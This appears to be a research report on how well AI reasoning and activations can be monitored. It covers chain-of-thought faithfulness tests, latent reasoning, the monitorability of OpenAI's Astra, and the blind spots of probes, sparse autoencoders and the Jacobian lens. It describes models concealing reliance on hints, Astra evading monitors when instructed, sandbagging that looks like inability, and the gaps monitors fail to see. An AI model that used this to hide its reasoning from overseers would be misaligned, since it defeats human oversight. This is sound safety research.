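A model can also write a chain of thought that leaves out what determined its answer. Researchers often test for this by putting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the answer changes. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) applied this test to versions of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, by adding a sentence in which the user suggests the correct answer. A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave the suggested answer with the hint and a different one without it. A monitor then had to detect this reliance from the hinted run alone. Some of the models made little use of hints, so the researchers first fine-tuned those models to use them.

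On maths problems, reliance on the hint was often visible. When the model with written reasoning relied on the hint, its answer contradicted its last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On commonsense questions, the model usually wrote reasoning that fitted its answer. The option it chose was missing from the reasoning in 26% of the cases where it relied on the hint, compared with 7% otherwise. A maths problem usually has one correct result, whereas people can argue plausibly for several answers to a commonsense question.

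To check this explanation, Ferreira and his co-authors paired each commonsense case that relied on a hint with a chain of thought from another example. The monitor's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random case with the behaviour higher than a random case without it, rose from 0.68 to 0.82. Guessing gives 0.5. The monitor had evidently been relying on mismatches, which were rare in the model's own reasoning.

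OpenAI found a similar problem in Astra. In one test, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but its written reasoning justified them on grounds that seemed independent of that opinion. Longer chains of thought did not close the gap with Sol on this test.

Astra is also better at following instructions about what its chain of thought should look like. OpenAI measured this by pairing ordinary test questions with demands such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to think about anything except a trivia question, Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a desk and still answered the question correctly. The question probably required memory more than reasoning, so the answer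 didn't depend on what Astra wrote. OpenAI treats a low compliance rate as reassuring because it suggests that a model can't reshape its reasoning on purpose. A high rate removes that reassurance, but it doesn't show that a model would reshape its reasoning unprompted.

### Reasoning in continuous vectors

Some architectures remove the need for written reasoning by using latent reasoning. In Meta's COCONUT, for example, the model's final vector is fed back in as its next input without being converted to a token. If the 60-layer model above took 1,000 latent steps, it could chain all five million serial steps without producing anything readable.

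Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how opaque depth grows in several designs. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens, $D$ the width of the activations and $K$ the number of latent steps. The expressions omit constant factors.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from token to token | $(L + T)\log D$ |
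| Transformer with latent reasoning | $K L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Model with an unreadable memory that persists between queries | no limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, falls between these designs. Looping 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as an ordinary 120-layer model, so a little looping need not take a model outside the usual range. Looping is a concern because developers can easily add more of it. Sheffield and the other Redwood researchers estimate that doubling depth this way would match years of growth in ordinary models.

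There is more reason to expect text diffusion models, which repeatedly revise a whole passage, to remain readable. If people can read every draft, the opaque depth is that of a single revision. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that one such model keeps most of the transparency benefits of an ordinary chain of thought, but warns that future latent-reasoning models may not. People might still learn less from readable drafts than from a chain of thought, which often sets out an argument in order.

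Ferreira, Aziz and Titov also tested whether latent reasoning makes a model harder to monitor. They compared four kinds of model. The first answered immediately, the second reasoned in writing, and the other two used latent reasoning. One of the latent models, CODI, learns to match the internal state that written reasoning would have produced just before the answer. The other, SIM-CoT, also learns to make each latent vector correspond to a written step. The table gives the AUROC for detecting reliance on hints in datasets that the monitors had not trained on. The text monitor read only the answer from the first model, the written reasoning and answer from the second, and a rough translation of the latent vectors into words from the latent models. The probe read activations at the answer.

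| Reasoning | Maths, text | Maths, probe | Commonsense, text | Commonsense, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Written | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Latent, CODI | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Latent, SIM-CoT | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The type of task mattered more than whether the reasoning was written. But a monitor that saw only the answers could score 0.87 on maths, so much of what revealed the hint was probably never in the reasoning. The latent models also had only 1 billion parameters and took few latent steps. Earlier work had found that removing those steps didn't reduce accuracy on question answering, which suggests that they did little there. These results are a reason not to assume that latent reasoning defeats every monitor, but they provide little evidence about a large model that works out a plan over thousands of latent steps.

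### What OpenAI measured in Astra

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade chains of thought on legibility, meaning whether a person could follow them, and coverage, meaning whether they contained all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored well on difficult benchmarks, which suggests that written reasoning was still fairly easy to monitor in 2025. The paper presents these scores as a measure of default behaviour, not as a test against models that try to evade monitoring.

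In OpenAI's own tests, a second model monitors the first and answers a question about what it did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer, which steps led to a solution, or whether it cheated on a coding task. OpenAI compares the monitor's answers with known answers and reports a score that combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything. OpenAI runs each test three ways, showing the monitor only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything.

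Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, but it remained in the health test and in a test of destructive actions. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors that saw everything, the kind OpenAI uses in deployment, generally did worse. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra sometimes succeeded, and it was better at this than Sol.

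UK AISI could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases. Outsiders usually see only summaries of the reasoning, and up to 80% of those summaries were missing in UK AISI's long simulated cyber tasks.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than Sol. It reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violated security and safety restrictions less often than Sol in its alignment tests. It concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

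The cause is disputed. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct training pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that architecture did not cause the rise in Astra's control over it. Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 position paper and now at OpenAI, attributes the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes him and argues that the drop is too large for a jump in intelligence to explain. According to the commentary, Astra's general ability suggested that it would solve maths problems of 5 to 9 minutes in a single pass, but the measured figure was 30.9 minutes.

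Looping is one possible cause of the decline. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at the use of looped transformers in Astra, though several worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Sheffield and colleagues, writing after the release, call the cause unclear but think greater depth could have contributed significantly. OpenAI could help identify the cause by publishing Astra's depth relative to Sol's, since the comparison with GPT-4 doesn't rule out a large recent increase. If greater ability alone explains the decline, other companies' models are likely to show it too, whatever their architecture.

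### Do hard tasks stay visible?

OpenAI's main reassurance is that Astra doesn't seem able to hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so a task that requires written reasoning should remain visible. OpenAI tested this by giving Astra secret maths problems during coding jobs. The problems took the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved them, but a monitor with the full transcript detected the maths every time. This agrees with the depth argument that a calculation too long for one pass has to appear somewhere in the text.

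However, the monitor was set up to look for irrelevant maths, which is easy to spot in a coding job. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* objects that written reasoning can help with a forbidden task without revealing its purpose. For example, an agent might write out a delivery schedule that would work equally well for a harmless plan or a harmful one. The depth limit forces a model to write down intermediate results when the chain of reasoning is long, but the model may need only a few steps to choose what to use them for, and those fit easily into one pass.

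A long job can also consist of many short decisions. An agent's commands and files carry results from one pass to the next, just as its chain of thought does, so it can finish the job while writing very little reasoning. A monitor then has to rely on the agent's actions. OpenAI expects monitoring actions alone to catch many highly destructive acts. It helps much less when a model underperforms on a test, because deliberate failure can look exactly like inability.

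The reply also weakens gradually as models do more per forward pass, because they need to write down fewer intermediate results. A monitor then has less to read, even on tasks that still require some written reasoning. A standard transformer can do at most several thousand serial steps per token, but nobody has worked out which dangerous tasks need more than that. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore asks developers who rely on such monitoring to show that their models can't cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone. Each model needs its own test, and most outside researchers can't run one on Astra because OpenAI has no current plans to release the mode that turns off its reasoning.

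## How much of a model's activations do probes and sparse autoencoders miss?

When a model works something out within a single forward pass, its activations hold the only record of how it did so. Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the two most common tools for reading activations. Researchers train a probe to read one property chosen in advance, so it misses any property they didn't think to look for. An SAE splits activations into parts without a list of properties to look for, but it can miss anything too rare, too small or the wrong shape for those parts to capture.

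### Training a probe

To train a probe, researchers collect texts with known labels, such as statements marked true or false, run the model on them, and save the activation at one layer and one position in each text. They then fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activation. A common choice is logistic regression, which turns an activation $h$ into a probability:

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

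Training sets the vector $w$ and the number $b$. This probe is linear, meaning it measures only how far the activation extends along one direction, $w$. The researchers then check its accuracy on texts left out of training.

Board games are good for testing probes because researchers know the exact board position after each move. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a transformer that had learned chess from transcripts of moves. Linear probes read properties of the board from the transformer's activations with a score of 0.98 out of 1.

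A null result, in which the probe does no better than guessing, is much harder to interpret. It shows only that the researchers, with the data they had, found no probe of that kind that could read the property at that layer and position. They may have had too few examples or looked in the wrong place. In the small model Gemma-2-2B, for example, information about a word's first letter has moved to the final token by layer 18, so a test on the word itself no longer finds it.

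The property may also be present in a form that a linear probe can't read. Suppose an activation stores two bits, $a$ and $b$, as coordinates that are each $+1$ or $-1$, and the property is whether they are equal. The equal cases, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, lie at opposite corners of a square, and the unequal cases lie at the other two. No straight line separates the two pairs. If all four cases are equally common, logistic regression learns $w = 0$ and gives a probability of 50% every time. A probe that could multiply the coordinates would be right every time, because $ab$ is $1$ when the bits match and $-1$ when they don't.

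### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu and colleagues (2020) made this precise in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They measure information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted readers, such as all linear probes. In slightly simplified notation:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to y) = L_{\mathcal{V}}(y) - L_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid h)$$

Here $L_{\mathcal{V}}(y)$ is the lowest average loss that any reader in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve when predicting the property $y$ without the activation, and $L_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid h)$ is the lowest it can achieve with the activation. The loss is higher when the reader gives the right answer a lower probability. In the two-bit example, the loss without the activation is 1 bit. Linear probes still have a loss of 1 bit when given the activation, so the usable information is 0. For readers that can multiply, the loss falls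 to 0, so the usable information is 1 bit.

Ordinary information theory puts no limit on the reader, so the information is 1 bit in both cases. Under this theory, processing a signal can never add information about its source, but it can increase usable information. If a later layer of the network multiplies $a$ by $b$ and stores the result, a linear probe will succeed at that layer after failing at an earlier one, and both results are correct.

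More powerful probes create a different problem, because they can learn the task themselves. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to detect this. They give every word a random label, so that "dog" might always be 7 and "run" always 3, and train the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The network can't have represented labels that researchers made up afterwards, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. If a probe scored 97% on grammar and 95% on random labels, its grammar score would be very little evidence that the network represents grammar.

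Another control is to probe an untrained network. In the chess work, probes on a transformer with random weights still scored 0.89 at detecting whether a player could castle. Castling rights correlate with the move number and the format of the transcript, so the probes could predict them from traces of the input without any representation of the board.

Even a probe that passes these controls may rely on information in the text instead of detecting how the model reached its answer. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested this by training monitors to predict, after a conversation, whether a hint or an injected instruction had changed the model's answer in the original run. Some monitors used the model's stored computations from that run. Others used computations from the same model processing a copy of the conversation,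 which the researchers had altered by paraphrasing the text, packing it into a single message or adding a system prompt.

In one comparison across four models, monitors using activations from the original run had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing. Monitors using a copy with an added system prompt had 0.95 to 0.97, and those using a paraphrase had 0.87 to 0.91. Across all the settings, using the original run raised AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best altered copy. It helped considerably more where paraphrasing the input changed what the model did, which suggests that the original activations contain extra information in borderline cases. Outside those cases, a high score from an activation monitor is weak evidence that it has detected the computation behind the behaviour.

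### Finding any algorithm in any network

Researchers have tried to get around the weaknesses of probes by intervening on activations as well as reading them. Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and must output "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. One possible algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. To test whether the network works this way, researchers run it on one input, take the part of the activation that supposedly records whether the first pair matches, and paste it into a run on another input. The intervention succeeds if the output changes as it would under the algorithm.

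The researchers first have to locate that part of the activation. They use an alignment map, an invertible function that rearranges the activation into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. Most studies allow only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction, and proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

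- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to lay out the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption, that no two inputs share an activation. A sufficiently flexible map can then in effect identify the input and compute the algorithm's variables itself. The assumption also makes it trivial to say that a layer "contains" a property of the input, since every layer then contains all of them.

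The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and they don't claim that anyone could learn it from limited data. They therefore trained flexible maps and tested them on new examples. On the matching task, these maps made more than 80% of interventions succeed in a network with random weights. They also used sentences where, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". On these, the maps reached 100% in randomly initialised language models, which can't do the task at all.

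Some algorithms were harder to fit. One that copies the first item stayed at about 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their maps. As a model with 410 million parameters trained, simpler and simpler maps became good enough, but linear maps came close to full success only once training was complete. A claim to have found an algorithm in a network therefore means little unless it comes with the complexity of the map and the score the same kind of map achieves on an untrained network. But nobody has a principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. Researchers who use only linear maps will miss anything the network stores in another form, but if they allow any map, they can find things that aren't there.

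### What an SAE leaves out

An SAE converts an activation into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form:

$$z = \sigma\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\bigr), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

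Each entry of $z$ says how strongly one feature is active, each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets weak entries to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + S(z),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and $S$ penalises having too many active features. In some versions $S$ is zero, and $\sigma$ simply keeps the $k$ strongest features. One SAE that Engels and colleagues studied had about 16,000 features, of which about 60 were active at a time.

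The remainder, $h - \hat h$, has several sources. The simplest is features that the SAE never learned, which are often rare. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common. This is worrying for monitoring because dangerous behaviour may well be rare in the data used to train an SAE.

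Some of the remainder may not be a sparse sum of directions. Models represent the days of the week around a circle, for example, and an SAE has to approximate the circle with several directions that each cover part of it. An activation may also have a dense component, spread over so many directions that reconstructing it would increase the sparsity penalty more than it would reduce the reconstruction error.

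Fitting errors add to what sparse autoencoders (SAEs) miss. Some features stop activating during training and contribute nothing. The reconstructed vectors also tend to be shorter than the original activations, by about 10% for Google's Gemma Scope SAEs. When Engels and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with a slower search for the best combination of features, the unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%.

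An SAE can also split one feature into several or merge several into one, and this may not show up in the size of the remainder. Suppose one direction, $w_1$, means "starts with S" and another, $w_2$, means "is the word *short*". When the model reads *short*, the activation is $w_1 + w_2$. An accurate dictionary would use two features, each with a strength of 1. But an SAE can learn a combined feature for *short* with the direction $w_1 + w_2$, and leave the "starts with S" feature inactive on that word. The reconstruction is identical, and the total strength falls from 2 to 1. If the penalty depends on total strength, training favours the dictionary with the combined feature.

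Shi and colleagues report an example of this in Gemma-2-2B. A feature that usually activated on words beginning with S did not activate on *short*, because a feature specific to that word encoded its spelling instead. Someone monitoring only the first feature would have concluded that no word beginning with S was present, even if the SAE had reconstructed the activation perfectly.

Merging features can reduce the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations in which 11 of 50 features were active on average, and trained an SAE that could use only five at a time. It learned mixtures of features that tend to occur together, with a mean squared error of 2.73. A dictionary of the 50 correct features, also limited to five at a time, had an error of 4.88, so anyone choosing by reconstruction error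 would have picked the wrong dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active features, though nobody knows the correct number for a real language model.

The researchers tested whether individual SAE features picked out properties of the board in the chess model. The best SAEs scored 0.48, against 0.98 for linear probes on the same activations. SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights scored 0.11, so the features did reflect something the model had learned. For language models, Shi and colleagues cite comparisons in which simple supervised methods usually beat SAE features at detecting a concept chosen in advance. The main advantage of SAEs is that they can suggest concepts nobody had thought to look for.

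A convincing description of a feature isn't strong evidence that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has learned the correct dictionary. One test measures how well a feature's written description predicts when the feature is active. Normally trained SAEs scored 0.90 on this test, and SAEs whose directions researchers had frozen at random values, or kept close to them, scored 0.87.

### Patterns in the remainder

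An SAE's error can be partly predicted from the original activation, so it is not pure noise. Engels and colleagues tested this in 2024 on SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models by fitting a linear function from the activation to the error. In summary, they reported that the function predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm, or length. In detail, it explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and between 70% and 95% of the variance in its squared length. Shi and colleagues point out that the error-vector figures are not shares of the total variance, because they average over coordinates that vary by different amounts.

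The result suggested that the SAEs were mostly failing to learn whole regions of the activation space. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. This is worse for a monitor than random error, because an SAE that misses something in one kind of context will probably miss it there every time.

Making SAEs larger helped only up to a point. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve for the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 1 minus the FVE, as the number of features $m$ increases:

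$$\text{FVU} \approx 0.186 + 2.708\, m^{-0.317}$$

An SAE with 16,384 features would miss about 31% of the model's activations, and one with a million features would miss about 22%. Extrapolation from one family of SAEs suggests that even an infinitely large one would miss 18.6%, but this doesn't prove that no other method could do better.

Adding features to the SAE mainly reduced the linearly predictable part of the error, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers. The nonlinear part also seemed to contain fewer ordinary features, since a new SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part. But when SAE reconstructions replaced the model's activations, both parts of the error made its predictions worse, roughly in proportion to their size.

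### A remainder of 1% that decides the behaviour

Effects that are proportional on average can still be very uneven. As in the earlier example of three bits, a tool can have a high FVE and still miss the one variable that matters. Suppose an activation has independent coordinates $u$ and $v$, with variances of 99 and 1, and a dictionary captures $u$ exactly but misses $v$ entirely. Its FVE is 0.99. If the model refuses a request whenever $v$ is positive and complies otherwise, the dictionary gives no information about whether it will refuse.

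Other tools can find the missing coordinate. The remainder, $(0, v)$, is a linear function of the activation, so the test that Engels and colleagues used would predict it perfectly. Researchers would then know that the dictionary was missing something systematic, but not what it meant. A linear probe trained on examples of refusal and compliance would find $v$ quickly, but someone would first have to think of studying refusals.

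Researchers could also run the model on the dictionary's reconstructions. With $v$ fixed at zero, the model would never refuse. Anyone would notice this in a test where the original model often refuses, but they might miss it on general text. If the missing coordinate matters at one token in a million and getting it wrong adds 10 to the loss there, the average loss rises by only 0.00001.

In real networks, too, variance poorly predicts what affects behaviour. Shi and colleagues cite a case in which the direction with the most variance had almost no effect on the output after the first token, though an SAE used 593 features to represent it. Conversely, a small share of the variance can carry much of what a model can report in words.

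The closest real counterpart to the 99-to-1 example comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates. Early layers write them, and they draw the attention of later layers to particular tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten models, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. Call that share $w_1$. The total FVU is then a weighted average:

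$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\, \text{FVU}_{\text{main}} + (1 - w_1)\, \text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs rebuild the main direction almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes and

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}.$$

In the 99-to-1 example, $w_1$ is 0.99 and the ratio is 100, because the dictionary leaves 1% of the total variance unexplained but 100% of the variance outside $w_1$. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside $w_1$ unexplained, a ratio of about 890.

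The same direction also distorts attempts to find the most important features. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions, then retrained the SAEs from different random starting points. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run. Each SAE had rebuilt the main direction from a different set of partly aligned features, and removing any one of them upset the balance among the others.

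The proposed remedy is to remove the main direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recurred in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It helped less with the error outside the main direction, which fell by 33.9% in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models tested.

The extreme ratios come from SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained themselves, and the ratios are lower in published toolkits. In Gemma Scope 2, the FVU outside the main direction is about 2.1 times the total FVU, and some other toolkits reduce the problem by normalising activations first. The problem is still a good reason for developers to report the FVE with the largest direction removed.

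### Changes that barely register

The FVE measures how well an SAE rebuilds typical activations. A monitor also needs the features to change when something important in the input changes. Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this by taking pairs of similar sentences, such as one in which a patient receives 3 doses and one in which the patient receives 8. If $z$ and $z'$ are the feature lists for the two sentences, the SAE's response to the change is

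$$D = \frac{\lVert z' - z \rVert}{\lVert z \rVert},$$

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. When $D$ is 0, the difference between the two sentences is unobserved. When it is merely small, a monitor with a fixed threshold will probably miss it.

Balogh tested SAEs on pairs of texts that differed by a typo, a negation, a synonym, a number, word order or a substitution that changed the meaning. The SAEs responded very unevenly to these differences, so Balogh added a penalty for unevenness to the training objective. With the penalty, the average response among the weakest fifth of pairs rose by 0.056 in GPT-2, 0.130 in Gemma 2 and 0.132 in Qwen 2.5, while the average reconstruction error on ordinary text changed by no more than 0.0006. Two SAEs can therefore have almost the same FVE but differ noticeably in what they respond to. Two other common training objectives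 barely changed the unevenness.

The SAEs had only 4,096 features each. A larger response doesn't guarantee that a monitor can use it, and a weak response isn't always a fault, since a synonym or a typo shouldn't change much. The dose example is less alarming because anyone reading the text can see the number. Balogh is more concerned about distinctions such as negation or the severity of a condition, which may not depend on any single word.

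### Error nodes

An SAE describes activations at one point in a network. Researchers at Anthropic developed attribution graphs in 2025 to follow a computation from layer to layer. Each graph covers one prompt and shows which features influenced which others as the model produced its output. The graphs use transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to predict a feed-forward network's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation.

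The transcoders are imperfect, so the researchers add an error node at every layer and every position in the text. Each node contains the difference between the true output and the transcoder's output. With these nodes included, the substitute network gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the explanation is good. But the graph does show where the explanation is incomplete, whereas an SAE's feature list doesn't show what the SAE failed to reconstruct.

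Another measure of what is missing is the share of paths from input to output, weighted by strength, that avoid error nodes. For an 18-layer model, this was 37% when each transcoder wrote only to its own layer and 61% when transcoders could also write to later layers. Much of the gain probably came from shorter paths, whose average length fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. If each step avoided error nodes independently and with the same probability, that probability would be about 76% in the first case and 81% in the second, so an explanation that is quite good at each step can still miss a large part of a long path.

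Shi and colleagues list this figure alongside other published estimates of what such tools miss. The Gemma result comes from Engels and colleagues, and the other three come from Anthropic.

| Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Share of activation variance that SAEs explained | at least 65% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Share of variance that an infinitely large SAE would leave unexplained, by extrapolation | 18.6% |
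| An 18-layer model | Share of weighted paths that pass through an error node | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Share of prompts for which attribution graphs gave satisfying insight, in the researchers' own judgement | about 25% |

They warn that these numbers measure different things and that nobody has a way to convert one into another. In the 99-to-1 example, the remainder is only 1% of the variance, but every path to the decision to refuse would pass through it. The results for the Claude models are also hard for outsiders to repeat because Anthropic has not released the weights.

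Researchers can test how much SAE error nodes matter by removing them. Shi and colleagues describe a study of small open models in which about 100 SAE features explained most of a model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. The researchers kept the error nodes in place for that measurement, but removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The interpretable features therefore accounted for the behavior only alongside error nodes that nobody had interpreted. Any guarantee based on those features would need a separate bound on the error nodes' effect.

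Error nodes don't capture everything a graph leaves out. Anthropic's method fixes the model's attention patterns at the values they had on the original prompt, so the graph can show what information moved between positions, but not why the model attended where it did.

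## Which internal states can a model put into words?

The information in a model's activations can also be divided into what the model could report if asked and what shapes its text without being available for it to mention. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool for finding the first kind. They applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

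### From an activation to a list of words

A transformer scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying its final activation by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token, and uses those scores to pick the next token. This doesn't work for an activation from a middle layer, because the later layers have not yet transformed it. The Jacobian lens approximates all the later layers with a single matrix.

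Suppose someone changes the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ by a small amount $\delta$. The final activation at that position, or at any later position $t'$, then changes by approximately

$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta.$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of each number in the earlier activation on each number in the final one. It differs from prompt to prompt, since a model may use the concept of a spider to count legs in one text and to set a mood in another. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

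$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Effects that recur across contexts survive the averaging, and effects peculiar to one context mostly cancel. To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's usual last steps, a rescaling and the unembedding:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

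The softmax turns scores into probabilities. Sorting them gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider" at middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

An older tool, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly, as if the later layers changed nothing. This works well only near the end of the network. The tuned lens learns a matrix that predicts the model's output, so it tends to show the answer without the intermediate steps. On a prompt where the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers.

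### The J-space

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction in the residual stream that belongs to one token. Call it $v_w$ for the word $w$. There are more words than dimensions, so a combination of enough word vectors can reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time, and only in positive amounts. The J-space is the set

$$\Bigl\{\sum_w a_w v_w \;:\; a_w \ge 0,\ \text{at most } k \text{ of the } a_w \text{ are nonzero}\Bigr\},$$

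with $k$ usually no more than 25. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set, and the remainder is the difference between the two. If the stream has two numbers, the word vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and $k = 1$, the J-space consists of two rays from the origin. The activation $(3,1)$ then has the J-space component $(3,0)$ and the remainder $(0,1)$.

At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 word vectors were active above chance. Together they never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained. Share of variance is a poor measure of their importance, as it was for the small coordinate that decided whether a model refused.

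The number of active vectors also overstates the number of ideas, because several words may describe one object or scene, as the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache point out in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Gurnee and colleagues tested capacity with lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those the model had already read ranked in the lens's top 25 in at least one middle layer, and only one or two did in any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list ranked there after the model had read the first few, including animals it hadn't reached yet. A monitor that finds "whale" in the lens may therefore have detected only that the topic is animals.

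### Changing what a model reports

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether these word vectors affect what a model reports by telling the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". They then replaced the part of the activation along the soccer vector with an equally large part along the rugby vector, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, and the model answered "Rugby".

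That result follows partly from the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on output words. For a fairer test, the researchers made concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the model's activation just before it responded to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance. They repeated the swaps with each part, scaled to the same size, and counted how often the new item was among the model's five most likely next words.

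A second test used questions with an unspoken middle step, like the one about the spider. The researchers made a vector for the middle step by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. The J-space component accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance in this test. They counted a swap as successful if the answer matching the new middle step became the model's most likely next word.

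| Part swapped | Reported item reached the top five | Two-step answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Later layers could recompute a concept from the remainder and write it back into the J-space. In the last row, the researchers blocked most of this indirect route, and the remainder then had almost no effect on either task.

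The test scales both parts to the same size, although a component with 6.5% of the variance is normally only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The test therefore shows which part has more influence at equal size, not how much each contributes in an ordinary run.

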